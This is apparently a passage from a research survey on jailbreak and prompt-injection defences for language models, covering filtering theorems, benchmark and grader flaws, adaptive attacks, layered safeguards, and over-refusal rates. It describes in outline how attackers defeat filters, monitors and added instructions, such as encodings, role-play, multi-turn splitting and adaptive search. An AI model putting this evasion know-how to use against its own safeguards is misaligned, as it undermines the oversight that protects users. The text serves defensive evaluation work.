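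The conference version of the work, *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2026), adds a small experiment with 1,097 known jailbreak prompts. Llama Guard 2 let through 34% of them in plain text and 66% to 88% when they were written in simple codes. These figures count every prompt the filter missed, whether or not a model could have decoded it and given a harmful answer. A stronger filter could also learn to read simple codes, so the experiment illustrates the gap in ability between filter and model but doesn't test the theorem.

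A separate theorem in both versions covers output filters, including those that read the prompt and have more computing power than the model. It applies when neither the model nor the filter can tell from the text whether an answer will do harm. The researchers' example is a complex business plan that cuts costs by subtly excluding certain kinds of client. They acknowledge that an output filter is trivial to build when harm is easy to recognise. Harm is usually much easier to recognise in step-by-step instructions for a weapon than in such a plan.

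*Checking Leakage Witnesses versus Certifying Bounded Non-Leakage* (2026) similarly shows that a filter can guarantee safety if it can run the test that defines harm and has one reply that it knows to be safe. It substitutes that reply whenever an answer fails the test. Without such a filter, there is no known efficient way, in general, to prove that no prompt will make a defence leak, though finding one such prompt proves that the defence fails.

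### What the proofs leave open

Amer and colleagues prove that even where a perfect filter is impossible, the average error has no lower limit above zero. For any fixed pattern of use, there is a filter that blocks everything forbidden and wrongly blocks harmless answers as rarely as one likes. The proof doesn't provide a practical way to build such a filter, but it shows that undecidability doesn't force filters to err often.

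A low average error is little comfort if attackers choose the prompts. If a share α of uses come from attackers, a share σ of those succeed, and each success does harm of at least λ, the expected harm per use is at least

α × σ × λ

If one use in 10,000 is an attack and one attack in 100 succeeds, one use in a million does harm, however well the filter handles ordinary traffic. A filter that is hard to beat can reduce the number of people who try to attack and the share of them who succeed. Those who succeed may also get worse answers. The disguises that Cunningham and colleagues tested, for example, made Claude much less accurate.

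*Bits Leaked per Query* (2025) measures how much information each visible reply gives an attacker and studies the fewest queries needed to bring the attacker's chance of failure below a chosen level. This gives developers a reason to limit both what replies reveal and how many attempts each user gets.

Some impossibility results are less damaging to defenders than they sound. *The Defense Trilemma* (2026) proves that a defence that rewrites prompts to stop prompt injection can't make every prompt safe if it leaves safe prompts unchanged and never turns two different prompts into the same one. Each safe prompt is already its own rewritten version, so turning an unsafe prompt into a safe one would give two prompts the same rewritten version. The theorem doesn't apply to defences that discard information in this way, such as a filter that replaces every flagged prompt with the same harmless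 text.

### Designs that escape the assumptions

Ball and colleagues' theorem about prompts assumes that the filter is outside the model, has much less computing power than the model and sees only the prompt. Self-review by a full copy of the model avoids the gap in computing power, provided the copy takes the time to decode what it reads. An output filter can catch a disguised request that a prompt filter missed, because a model that has decoded the request may answer it in plain words, so the attacker has to disguise the answer as well.

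The theorem doesn't cover linear probes, because they read the model's activations. If the model decodes a hidden request, a probe may be able to detect the result without repeating the work. Probes also take little compute to run, so they are an exception to Ball and colleagues' conclusion that developers must spend at least as much on safety as on capability. But this doesn't prove that probes work as a defence. Glukhov and colleagues, whose results also don't cover checks on a model's internals, warn that it could be hard to guarantee that such checks are reliable.

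*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (Villa, Kohno and colleagues, 2026) offers a formal counterpoint to the claim that judgement must be part of the model. It proves that a designer can treat helpfulness and harmlessness as separate requirements and soundly combine the parts built for each. This supports modular design, but someone still has to build a part that reliably prevents harm.

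### Removing the knowledge

All these defences leave the forbidden knowledge in the model. Dutt, Mao and Chattopadhyay (2026) argue in *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering* that training which only makes harmful answers less likely never makes them impossible. In their tests, giving filters more computing power reduced the rate of harmful answers, but the rate levelled off above zero. They identified harm by keywords, so some of the answers still counted as harmful may have been harmless. Zero is also a very demanding standard, since even a program that picked words at random would have a tiny chance of writing a harmful answer.

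A common reply to the theorems is that users can't extract what a model hasn't learned. The Chinese company Moonshot partly tried to limit what its model learned with Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights (parameters) anyone can download. Constantin reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) that the company removed cyberattack material from the training data before releasing the weights. Removing such material matters more for a downloadable model, because people can run it without filters and retrain it to stop refusing.

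AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports that Moonshot said it had reduced the offensive hacking abilities of its new Kimi model. Moonshot also presents the model as a rival to the best American models at coding. Hacking depends heavily on general programming skill, which Moonshot had reason to keep, so removing material about cyberattacks probably leaves some of the hacking ability in place.

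Specific facts may be easier to remove than skills, but a model can sometimes reconstruct them. *Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks* (2026) finds that users may be able to recover a withheld fact through permitted questions if evidence for it is scattered through the model's remaining knowledge. A user can also paste the missing material into the prompt, in which case the developer must again rely on filters and refusals.

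## Tests on fixed sets of prompts

Filters and refusals can't be perfect, so developers need to know how often these defences fail. The cheapest way to measure this is a static test, in which the same list of prompts is run against every defence. Static tests are easy to repeat, but their results depend heavily on the choice of attacks, the number of attempts and the grader.

### How a static test works

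Researchers start with a list of forbidden requests in plain words. They disguise each one with an attack, such as a fictional frame, a translation or a string of gibberish found by a search program. Then they send the disguised requests to a model with and without the defence, and a grader decides which answers count as successful jailbreaks.

Papers report the difference between the two attack success rates in different ways. If a filter lowers the rate from 40% to 10%, one paper might report a drop of 30 percentage points and another a 75% reduction.

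Testing plain requests alongside disguised ones shows how much of the harm comes from the attacks. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) did this with 264 requests, 11 attacks and eight models that anyone can download. The share of unsafe answers rose from 11.08% to 18.65% under attack. It rose by about 21 percentage points on average for the three smaller models, but fell for three of the five larger ones. Those three may have resisted the attacks, failed to understand them, or refused because they recognised the disguise. A model that has learned to refuse a disguise may also refuse harmless requests written in the same way.

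### The standard test sets

Many papers take their requests or their grader from HarmBench, JailbreakBench or StrongREJECT, all from 2024. *HarmBench* (2024) aimed to make results comparable between papers, and ran 18 attack methods on 33 models. Its 510 harmful behaviours cover subjects such as cybercrime, misinformation and chemical weapons. Some are "contextual", which *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) explains as placing the request in a realistic story or personal situation. HarmBench's grader is a version of Llama 2 13B retrained to decide whether an answer carries out the requested behaviour.

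JailbreakBench is smaller, with 100 harmful requests. Its grader is a general-purpose language model that follows fixed instructions and gives each answer a yes-or-no verdict. StrongREJECT's main contribution is a more detailed grader. It scores a refusal 0. It rates any other answer on how specific and how convincing it is, and combines the two ratings into a score between 0 and 1. A vague answer therefore scores low even though the model didn't refuse.

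The HarmBench and JailbreakBench requests, combined with well-known attacks, no longer distinguish good defences from bad ones on the strongest models. Luo and Han (2026), in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, found that attacks almost never succeeded in pilot runs on the most advanced commercial models, so they compared defences on weaker ones. If attacks succeed on 1% of requests without a defence, every defence that doesn't raise that rate will score between 0% and 1%.

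Old attacks contribute more to this problem than old requests do. Prompts that tell the model to play an unrestricted character succeeded on 95% to 100% of the 100 JailbreakBench requests against Vicuna, a small model from 2023, but on at most 1% against GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4. An attack that sets the same requests inside a larger structured task succeeded on 98% against GPT-4o and 60% against Claude, though it had 36 attempts per request instead of five. Hong and colleagues found a similar contrast on GPT-5.2, where 16 attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time on average but one automated search reached 41.8%.

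Luo and Han suspect that a few of JailbreakBench's requests no longer break developers' rules, which would explain why newer models sometimes answer them without any jailbreak. None of the 2026 comparisons described here used StrongREJECT's own questions, so they don't show whether those questions are also too easy.

### Defences against prompts already in circulation

A defence should at least stop prompts that anyone can copy from the internet. *Breaking the Assumptions* (Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy, 2026) tested five prompt-side defences on six open models, using 100 jailbreak prompts collected from more than 40 public sources. Without any defence, Gemma 4, DeepSeek-R1, OLMo 3.1 and Qwen 3.6 refused all 100. The table shows attack success rates for the other two models and the average for all six.

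| Defence | How it treats the prompt | Phi-4 | Granite 4.1 | Average of six models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 24% | 56% | 13.3% |
| SmoothLLM | changes random characters in ten copies and takes a majority vote | 38% | 49% | 15.2% |
| Erase-and-Check | deletes text from the end and checks what remains | 20% | 43% | 13.2% |
| Self-denoised smoothing | hides 30% of the words and has the model fill them in | 36% | 28% | 10.7% |
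| Semantic smoothing | rewords seven copies and takes a majority vote | 32% | 62.5% | 16.0% |
| Perplexity filter | blocks unpredictable text | 11% | 52% | 11.5% |

None of the five defences helped consistently. Most of them rely on features of machine-generated gibberish, which usually sits at the end of a prompt and stops working if a few characters are changed. But a role-play prompt keeps its meaning after a few typing errors or a rewording. The perplexity measure flagged no prompts at any of the five thresholds tried.

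Pratap and colleagues conclude that defences can make models less safe, because attacks succeeded more often than with no defence in 11 of the 30 combinations of model and defence. Their evidence is weaker than it looks. Five of the 11 involve Erase-and-Check or the perplexity filter. As the paper describes them, these defences only block prompts, so they have no obvious way to make a model answer a prompt it would otherwise refuse. Chance or grading errors may explain those five cases. The largest increase, 14 points for SmoothLLM on Phi-4, would arise by chance about 3% of the time, but one such result among 30 comparisons is not surprising.

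Hong and colleagues offer better evidence that a defence can backfire, because they turned off the models' randomness and compared answers request by request. One defence they tested, RPO, adds safety text optimised by a program. On five open models, it changed the answer from safe to harmful for 19.5% of plain harmful requests. It also raised the average attack success rate from 37.9% to 41.2%, although a second grader found no clear change.

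Pratap and colleagues' results suggest that choosing a well-trained model protects more than adding one of these defences to a poorly trained one, but this held only for single prompts. They also ran 1,000 scripted conversations per model, each spreading a request over four turns, while a monitor reread the conversation after each turn. DeepSeek-R1, which had refused all 100 single prompts, was jailbroken in 75.7% of these conversations, and only OLMo's rate was as low as 5%. Across the six models, the monitor flagged 12% of the successful jailbreaks and 15% of the other conversations.

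Niloy and Rahaman (2026), in *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses*, got a more encouraging result from a reminder in the system prompt to refuse harmful requests however the user frames them. They tested seven open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, but tried defences on only two, with 20 prompts each. On Mistral-7B, half of the attacks succeeded without the reminder and 10% with it. On Llama-3.1-8B, the reminder cut the success rate from 45% to 5%. A list of banned patterns cut it to 35% on Mistral and 25% on Llama. Having the model paraphrase the prompt first cut the rate to 5% on Llama but raised it to 60% on Mistral, an increase of only two prompts.

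These figures come from a crude grader with known faults and a single attempt per prompt. Luo and Han tested a similar reminder with more attempts and stronger attacks, and it had little effect. On Vicuna, the structured-task attack's success rate fell only from 100% to 96% of requests, and an attack in which another model rewrites the request succeeded on 92%, about the same as before.

### Whether combined defences add up

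Luo and Han's main experiment tested 15 defences singly and in combination. Some check the prompt, some modify it and some check the answer together with the prompt. The researchers used five attacks on the 100 JailbreakBench requests, with 5 to 80 attempts per request, depending on the attack. The table shows the average relative reduction in attack success on Vicuna and GPT-3.5. It also shows the change in win rate on ordinary questions, averaged over three newer models. The win rate is how often a judge model preferred a model's answers to those of a reference model.

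| Defence | Reduction in attack success | Change in answer quality |
|---|---|---|
| Safety reminder | 18.1% | −6.7% |
| Perplexity filter | 19.2% | −8.9% |
| Prompt Guard 2, on the prompt | 54.0% | −0.8% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard, on the prompt | 70.1% | −6.7% |
| Both of these prompt guards | 82.3% | −7.0% |
| Llama Guard 3, on the exchange | 67.0% | −4.1% |
| WildGuard, on the exchange | 70.8% | −6.8% |
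| Both of these exchange guards | 83.7% | −7.4% |
| All four guards | 94.6% | −7.8% |
| All four guards, the reminder and GuardReasoner | 97.4% | −9.2% |

Combining defences helped most when they caught different attacks. On Vicuna, the perplexity filter cut the success rate of one gibberish attack from 93% to 1%, but did nothing against prompts that add rules about wording to make a refusal hard to write. Prompt Guard 2 blocked all of those prompts but let the gibberish attack succeed on 60% of requests. Used together, the two defences held the gibberish attack to 1% and the wording-rule attack to 0%.

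Adding a second defence helps little when it misses the same prompts as the first. Against the structured-task attack on Vicuna, the success rate was 19% with the two prompt guards alone and 20% with the two exchange guards added. Against the attack that has another model rewrite the request, adding the exchange guards cut the rate from 48% to 4%. Guards of the same kind also differed widely in strength. Used alone on the exchange, YuFeng-XGuard reduced attack success by only 15.8%, far less than Llama Guard 3 or WildGuard.

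The gains carried over to newer models. Luo and Han tried three of their combinations on GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite with 200 HarmBench requests, few of which overlap with JailbreakBench's. The largest combination stopped every attack on GPT-5.4-mini, but the structured-task attack still succeeded on 16.5% of requests to Gemini.

Average reductions can hide a large gap in a defence. On GPT-5.4-mini, a light combination of Prompt Guard 2 and WildGuard reduced attack success by 90.4% on average, compared with 92.3% for the four guards. But the rewriting attack succeeded on 21.5% of requests against the light combination and on none against the four guards. The averages are close partly because the gibberish attack worked on only four of the 200 requests without a defence. The four guards cut that to one, a 75% reduction that lowers their average.

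### How much the grader matters

All these rates depend on graders that make mistakes. Mu (2026), in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, compared six graders with human labels on two sets of answers. On the first set, which included refusals, JADES was the most accurate. It splits a harmful question into weighted parts and scores the answer to each. It matched the human labels on 92.3% of answers, compared with 89.5% for StrongREJECT and 88.3% for HarmBench.

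The second, harder set had 330 answers that were not refusals, and people judged 73 of them to be successful jailbreaks. The counts below are calculated from the percentages Mu reports.

| Grader | Real successes found | Real successes missed | Failures counted as successes | Total successes reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JADES | 67 | 6 | 10 | 77 |
| StrongREJECT | 65 | 8 | 15 | 80 |
| JailbreakBench | 55 | 18 | 30 | 85 |

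JailbreakBench's grader would give a success rate of 25.8%, not far from the human figure of 22.1%, even though more than a third of the successes it counted were wrong. Its false positives and missed successes partly cancel out here, but they may not do so once a defence is in place. The grader wrongly flagged 30 of the 257 failed attempts as successes. If a defence stopped every real success but the model kept giving safe answers of the same kind instead of refusing, the grader would still give a success rate of about 12%. A model trained for safe completion might well answer this way.

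Mu replaced the original judge models with a single newer one for all the graders except HarmBench's, so the scores reflect the graders' methods more than the versions used in other papers. Each set's human labels came from a team that had proposed one of the six graders. JADES did best on both sets, including the one its own team didn't make.

The information a grader receives can matter even more than its design. HarmBench's grader takes both an answer and a description of the harmful behaviour. Hong and colleagues ran it twice on the same saved answers to one attack, first with the full jailbreak prompt as the description and then with the original plain request. It judged 83% to 94% of the answers harmful with the jailbreak prompt and 3% to 18% with the plain request, depending on which model had helped to write the attack. A grader that saw only the answers judged 27% to 61% of them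 harmful.

Niloy and Rahaman's simple grader searched for stock refusal phrases but matched only straight apostrophes, so it counted refusals with curly apostrophes as successful jailbreaks. Such refusals made up 49 of the 102 successes it reported for Llama-3.1-8B. When a language model graded the same answers, Llama-3.1-8B's jailbreak rate fell from 40.8% to 18.4%, and an apparent large difference from the older Llama-3-8B disappeared. The defence results for Llama-3.1-8B came from the faulty grader, so some of the reminder's apparent benefit may come from a change in how the model words its refusals.

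### Answers that comply but don't help

A model can comply with a forbidden request without giving the attacker anything useful. It may misread an encoded request, leave out the important steps or surround a few general facts with warnings. In Niloy and Rahaman's tests, their better grader classified 62.3% of answers to encoded or otherwise obscured requests as at least partly harmful, but only 7.1% as fully harmful. No one had checked that grader thoroughly against human labels, and a preliminary check by a non-expert found much lower rates of harm.

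An answer can also be detailed but wrong. Graders that look for specific, convincing text can miss mistakes, since checking a laboratory procedure takes expertise. Disguising a request can make errors in the answer more likely, as it did for Claude Opus 4 in Cunningham and colleagues' tests.

Jailbreaks tend to reduce the accuracy of stronger models less. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how 28 jailbreaks affected Claude models' accuracy on five sets of science questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost an average of 33.1% of its normal performance, while Claude Opus 4.6, with its reasoning set to the maximum, lost 7.7%. Accuracy fell more on reasoning-heavy questions than on those that mainly tested recall. Many static tests use small, old models, so they may overstate how useful those models' jailbroken answers would be. Jailbroken answers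 from current leading models are not necessarily as poor.

### Tests for false refusals

A defence that blocked everything would get a perfect score on a test of only forbidden requests. XSTest and OR-Bench therefore measure how often a model or filter refuses harmless prompts that resemble forbidden ones. Such a prompt might ask how to kill a frozen computer program. XSTest has 250 harmless prompts, and unsafe ones for contrast.

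On XSTest, GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite refused none of the harmless prompts without added defences. With Luo and Han's largest combination of defences, they refused 7.6% and 8.0% respectively, including questions about a fictional character's credit card details.

These rates are much higher than users would normally experience, because the test contains only borderline prompts. If one harmless request in 100 is borderline, and a filter wrongly blocks 8% of those and no others, it blocks 0.08% of harmless requests. The share of borderline requests varies between services, so developers have to measure false refusals in their own traffic.

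A defence can make ordinary answers worse even if it refuses few harmless prompts. The light combination of Prompt Guard 2 and WildGuard refused only 1.2% of XSTest's harmless prompts, but reduced answer quality by 6.3% on GPT-5.4-mini and 10.1% on Gemini. The largest combination refused more of the borderline prompts but slightly improved GPT-5.4-mini's answers and barely changed Gemini's. Hong and colleagues found a more extreme case in back-translation, a defence that infers the original prompt from the model's answer. On six commercial models, it lowered accuracy on multiple-choice questions by 78.5 percentage points while raising refusals by only 5.3 points.

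### What a pass or a fail means

A clear failure on a static test is useful evidence, provided the grader is reliable. If SmoothLLM lets through jailbreaks that anyone can find online, an attacker needs no special skill to beat it, and a developer can reject it as a defence against jailbreaks without running a more demanding test.

A pass is harder to interpret. Luo and Han chose their five attacks for how well they worked on models without added defences, and they acknowledge that this could leave out attacks designed to beat a particular defence. Published prompts can also end up in the training data of models and guards, which may then do well only because they have seen the prompts before. Maple and colleagues keep their attacks secret partly to prevent this. Secrecy keeps the prompts unfamiliar for longer, but a fixed list still doesn't test the changes a real attacker would make to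 a prompt after a refusal.

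## Tests against attackers who adapt

Bayoumi and colleagues tested the same defences on fixed prompts and against an attacker with ten tries, to measure how much an attacker gains from further attempts.

### One attempt and ten

The fixed test tried each of 300 harmful requests from HarmBench once against each defence. In the adaptive test, a second language model, Mistral-7B, received a description of each request's aim and wrote its own prompts. It revised its prompt after each reply and stopped at the first success. It had no access to the system prompt or to information about which defence was in use. The same classifier judged success in both tests.

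Three defences went through both tests. The self-reminder adds a note about safety after the user's message. Spotlighting wraps the message in markers and instructs the model to treat everything inside them as data. The layered defence does both, then adds self-review. The table shows attack success rates on Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B.

| Defence | Qwen, fixed prompts | Qwen, ten attempts | Llama, fixed prompts | Llama, ten attempts |
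|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.0% | 74.3% | 21.7% | 47.7% |
| Self-reminder | 23.3% | 60.3% | 8.0% | 16.3% |
| Spotlighting | 20.3% | 56.7% | 7.0% | 31.3% |
| Layered | 9.7% | 45.0% | 4.0% | 11.7% |

The layered defence had the lowest rate in every column, though its lead over the self-reminder on Llama with ten attempts could be due to chance. On Qwen it still failed on nearly half of the requests.

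The paper's claim that fixed prompts overstate protection on Qwen roughly threefold is too strong, because success against the undefended model also rose when attackers had ten attempts. Compared with no defence, the layered defence cut attack success on Qwen by 71% with fixed prompts and by 39% with ten attempts. On Llama the cuts were 82% and 75%. The fixed prompts badly underestimated how many attacks would succeed on both models, but on Llama they gave a fair idea of how much the layered defence helped.

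Testing with fixed prompts was a poor guide to which simple defence to choose. On Llama, spotlighting did about as well as the self-reminder against fixed prompts, but it failed almost twice as often as the self-reminder when the attacker had ten attempts. Bayoumi and colleagues suggest that an attacker can argue a model out of treating a message as data, but has less to argue against when the defence is a plain statement of a safety duty. If so, spotlighting should also have failed more often than the self-reminder over ten attempts on Qwen, but the two defences did not differ significantly there in either test.

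Hiding the replies from Mistral made little difference. On a sample of 100 requests, it beat undefended Qwen on 70 with the replies hidden and 72 with them visible, compared with 33 in the fixed test. Against the layered defence, it succeeded on 41 with the replies hidden and 48 with them visible, compared with 11 in the fixed test, so most of the rise came from repeated attempts. The seven extra successes with visible replies could be chance, and a more capable attacking model might benefit more from the replies.

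Results for individual requests were also quite random. When the researchers reran the ordinary attack with a new random seed, the totals were the same, 72 and 48, but about a quarter of the requests switched between success and failure.

### What the layers added and cost

Most of the layered defence's advantage in the fixed test came from the self-review. Bayoumi and colleagues saved every answer that the review blocked, so they could work out the results without it. On Qwen, the two prompt defences together would have let through 18.3% of requests, barely fewer than spotlighting alone. The review cut that rate to 9.7%, and on Llama it cut the rate from 6.0% to 4.0%.

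The two prompt defences overlap because both depend on the model continuing to obey an added instruction while it reads the attacker's text. The review instead depends on the model recognising harm in its own writing. It seems to have helped less against the adaptive attacker than against fixed prompts. On Qwen, the layered defence's failure rate was 52% lower than spotlighting's with fixed prompts, but only 21% lower when the attacker had ten attempts.

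The layered defence also raised false refusals on the harmless half of XSTest from 9.6% to 19.6% on Qwen and from 8.0% to 25.6% on Llama. Refusals of the harmful half hardly changed. The prompt defences caused most of the false refusals, since the review accounted for only 16 of the 49 on Qwen and 4 of the 64 on Llama. A developer might therefore do better to keep the review and drop one of the prompt defences.

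On Qwen, adaptive attack success fell by 11.7 points for each extra percentage point of false refusals with the self-reminder, but by only 2.9 points with the layered defence. Bayoumi and colleagues conclude that each further gain in robustness brings a larger increase in false refusals. Their Llama figures don't show this pattern, since the equivalent drops are 2.1 points for the self-reminder and 2.0 for the layered defence.

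They had first tried to avoid this drawback by defending only the prompts that a classifier flagged as risky, but the classifier missed too many harmful requests. In the final design, the drawback affects harmless requests too.

### Why ten attempts gave 45% instead of 64%

If every request had a 9.7% chance of succeeding on each attempt, and the attempts were independent, the success rate after ten would be

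1 − (1 − 0.097)^10 ≈ 0.64

The measured rate on Qwen was 45%. The likeliest reason is that some requests are much easier to get answered than others.

Suppose an attacker has 100 requests. If each has a 10% chance per attempt, about 10 succeed on the first attempt and 65 within ten. Now suppose that 50 of the requests have a 20% chance and the other 50 never work. The first attempt still succeeds on about 10. Within ten attempts, 89% of the vulnerable requests succeed, which makes about 45 in all. The later attempts are partly wasted on requests that will never work. The same holds for any spread of difficulty. If request i has chance p_i and the average is p, then

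average of [1 − (1 − p_i)^K] ≤ 1 − (1 − p)^K

and the two sides are equal for more than one attempt only if every request is equally difficult.

The 9.7% is only a rough guide to Mistral's chances, because it comes from HarmBench's prompts and Mistral wrote its own. Mistral's first attempts succeeded at rates within 7 percentage points of those on the fixed test, and a first-attempt rate of about 6% would lead to 45% after ten independent attempts even if all the requests were equally difficult. The results for the undefended model are firmer evidence that difficulty varied. Its first-attempt rate was at least 27%, which would lead to 96% under the same assumptions, but the measured rate was 74.3%. Some of that shortfall may instead have arisen because Mistral revised its prompts within one conversation and could have got stuck on a bad idea.

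Ten attempts don't reveal how the difficulty is spread, which matters for predicting what a more patient attacker would achieve. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, describe the spread with a beta distribution, a flexible curve with two parameters, α and β. For a large number of attempts N, the success rate is then approximately

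1 − C × N^(−α)

where C depends on α and β. The share of requests still unanswered shrinks much more slowly than it would if all requests were equally difficult. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) traces this slow climb to the many requests whose chance of success on a single attempt is very small.

If the chance of success per attempt varies across requests according to a beta distribution with a mean of 9.7% and α = 0.5, about 45% of requests succeed at least once in ten attempts, the same as in the example with 50 requests that never succeed. After 100 attempts the share rises to about 80%, while in the example it never exceeds 50%. A developer who had run only the ten-attempt test could not tell which of these results to expect after 100 attempts.

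More attempts on each request give a more precise estimate. Feng and colleagues made 100 attempts on each of 159 HarmBench requests and used the results to predict the success rate after 1,000, with an average error of 1.7 percentage points. A simpler method, which treated each request's observed success rate as its true rate, was off by 12 points, partly because it assumed that a request that had failed 100 times would never succeed.

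The ranking of attacks can also change as the number of attempts grows. On GPT-4.1-mini, an attack that randomly changes letters was initially less successful than one that uses a specially trained model, but had overtaken it by the fifteenth attempt. Nguyen and colleagues therefore recommend publishing a curve of success rate against the number of attempts. A single rate doesn't show whether an attack's success is about to level off.

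### When two layers multiply their protection

Developers often justify adding a layer by multiplying miss rates, which is right only if the layers' failures are unrelated. GPT-4 and its checking copy, for example, often failed on the same PAIR prompts. In general, the chance that two filters both miss the same prompt is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

where p₁ and p₂ are the two miss rates and ρ is the correlation between the misses. When both rates are 10%, a correlation of zero gives 1% and a correlation of 0.5 gives 5.5%. If the filters always miss the same prompts, the correlation is 1 and the second filter adds nothing.

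Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, tested checks on the actions of AI agents, alone and in pairs, using 560 actions that the checks should have blocked. Two language models acting as judges each missed 10.5%. If their misses were independent, together they would have missed 1.1%, but they missed 5.2%. A set of fixed rules missed 13.4% alone and 1.3% when paired with one of those judges, close to the 1.4% expected if their misses were independent. The rules match patterns in the text and the judges interpret it, so they tended to make different mistakes.

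Nobody was trying to beat the checks in that experiment, and Yang warns that someone who knows the rules can write an action that matches none of them. Even without an attacker, the rules missed 52.9% of the dangerous actions in a set from an area they had not been written for.

Multiplying two layers' miss rates can underestimate how often both fail when some requests are harder to block than others, even if the layers have nothing in common. Suppose again that half of the requests never work, and that the other half get past each layer 20% of the time. Each layer then misses 10% of all requests. If the layers fail independently on any given vulnerable request, both miss 4% of the vulnerable requests, or 2% of all requests. Multiplying the overall miss rates gives only 1%. The same variation in difficulty that slows an attacker who keeps retrying therefore also makes a second layer less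 useful.

Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, found this effect in real defences. They put seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B, an old and weakly protected model, and attacked each safeguard separately with 100 requests. Apart from the guard classifier, the safeguards tended to fail on the same requests, with an average correlation of 0.585. But two runs of the same attack with no safeguard had a correlation of 0.62. Controlling for how easily each request succeeded against the model alone removed 71% of the association between safeguards.

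Bayoumi and colleagues found that, on Qwen, 73% of the requests that beat spotlighting also beat the self-reminder. That does not show a large shared weakness, because it is only 13 percentage points higher than the 60% of all requests on which the attacker beat the self-reminder.

Even when a request can get past each layer separately, it may need a different wording for each, and no single prompt may beat them all. To test this, Alotaibi and Ahmed attacked the six safeguards other than the guard classifier as one system. The attack succeeded on 57% of requests, more than the 47% that had beaten all six separately. They attribute this to interactions between the layers, since some safeguards alter the text that later ones receive.

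Luck probably explains part of the gap. The researchers also tested two safeguards that blocked almost none of these attacks. Attacks on the pair together succeeded for 72% of requests, while 65% of requests beat both safeguards when each was attacked separately. A request had to succeed in two separate random searches to count towards the lower figure, but in only one to count towards the higher. Either way, the six layers were not much better than the best of them alone, which let 65% of requests through.

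The guard classifier provided nearly all the protection, but how well it worked depended on the attacker. One search program had a 3% success rate against it, while an attacking language model reached 19% with about a thirtieth as many candidate prompts.

False refusals also accumulate across layers. Two filters that each wrongly block 1% of harmless requests will together block nearly 2% if they make different mistakes. Alotaibi and Ahmed's seven safeguards together refused 83% of harmless prompts written to resemble the harmful ones, although only 60% of those prompts had been refused by any safeguard on its own.

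### Twelve defences against stronger attackers

In October 2025, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere published *The Attacker Moves Second*, which tested 12 published defences against attackers who design their methods around a particular defence. Most of the 12 had originally been reported to keep attack success close to zero. For each one, the researchers picked the attackers they thought most likely to beat it.

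They used four kinds of attacker. The first was a program that used the target model's internal calculations to search for effective text. The second was a language model trained by reinforcement learning on the results of its own attacks. The third was a program that kept a pool of promising attacks and had a language model vary them. The fourth was a group of more than 500 people in a public contest with $20,000 in prizes. The table shows the results of the automated attacks.

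| Kind of defence | Defence | Main target | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added instructions | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | injection | over 95% |
| Added instructions | RPO | jailbreaks | 98% |
| Training on attacks | Circuit Breakers | jailbreaks | 100% |
| Training on attacks | StruQ | injection | every case tested |
| Training on attacks | MetaSecAlign | injection | 96% |
| Separate filter | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | injection | 90% or more |
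| Separate filter | PIGuard | injection | 71% |
| Hidden check | MELON | injection | 95% |
| Hidden check | Data Sentinel | injection | every case tested |

The hidden checks rely on something the attacker isn't supposed to know. Data Sentinel, for example, checks whether a model can still repeat a secret key after reading the suspect text. The attack succeeded against MELON 76% of the time when the attacker didn't know how the defence worked.

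The study tested only RPO and Circuit Breakers against jailbreaks, and the other ten defences against prompt injection. The filters whose design is public were small classifiers trained to spot injections, far weaker than the large exchange classifiers that now protect some commercial models. The study is strong evidence against added instructions and against training on a fixed collection of attacks, but only indirect evidence about filters against jailbreaks.

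A perfect score on a static test can be very misleading. A standard injection attack never succeeded against GPT-5 Mini, with or without a defence. The search program succeeded in 75% of scenarios with no defence and in 47% to 81% with one, depending on the defence.

Those figures also don't fully support the paper's conclusion that added instructions give no extra robustness. Spotlighting cut the search program's success on GPT-5 Mini from 75% to 47%, though it made almost no difference on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Nasr and colleagues ran the search only once per scenario and expect that more runs would break GPT-5 Mini too.

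PIGuard resisted attacks best among the filters, but it cut the share of ordinary tasks that Gemini 2.5 Pro completed from 74% to 39%. A filter that disrupts so much legitimate work would need a higher threshold in practice, and might then stop fewer attacks.

Adaptive attacks are also a problem for defences built for commercial use. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) developed probes that detect requests for help with hacking, and Google DeepMind drew on the work for probes it has deployed. The researchers say their methods do not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks.

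### Whether real attackers have such budgets

One objection is that few real attackers have these resources. Nasr and colleagues gave theirs plenty of computing power and, when testing filters, let the search program see the filter's confidence score, which a public service would normally hide. They defend using this much computing power as standard practice in security research, because they wanted to know whether each defence works, not how much effort it takes to break. But a chat service can benefit from a defence that a well-funded laboratory could break, if most would-be attackers give up first. Nasr and colleagues accept that filters are useful against unsophisticated attackers.

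Even allowing for this objection, the weakest defences did poorly. In scenarios where the search program succeeded within 800 queries, its median number of queries to the first success was between 13 and 110, depending on the model and defence. On Gemini 2.5 Pro it was 13 with no defence, 14 with spotlighting and 46 with PIGuard. Bayoumi and colleagues' attacker needed even less. It had ten attempts, ran on one consumer graphics card and took about four minutes per request.

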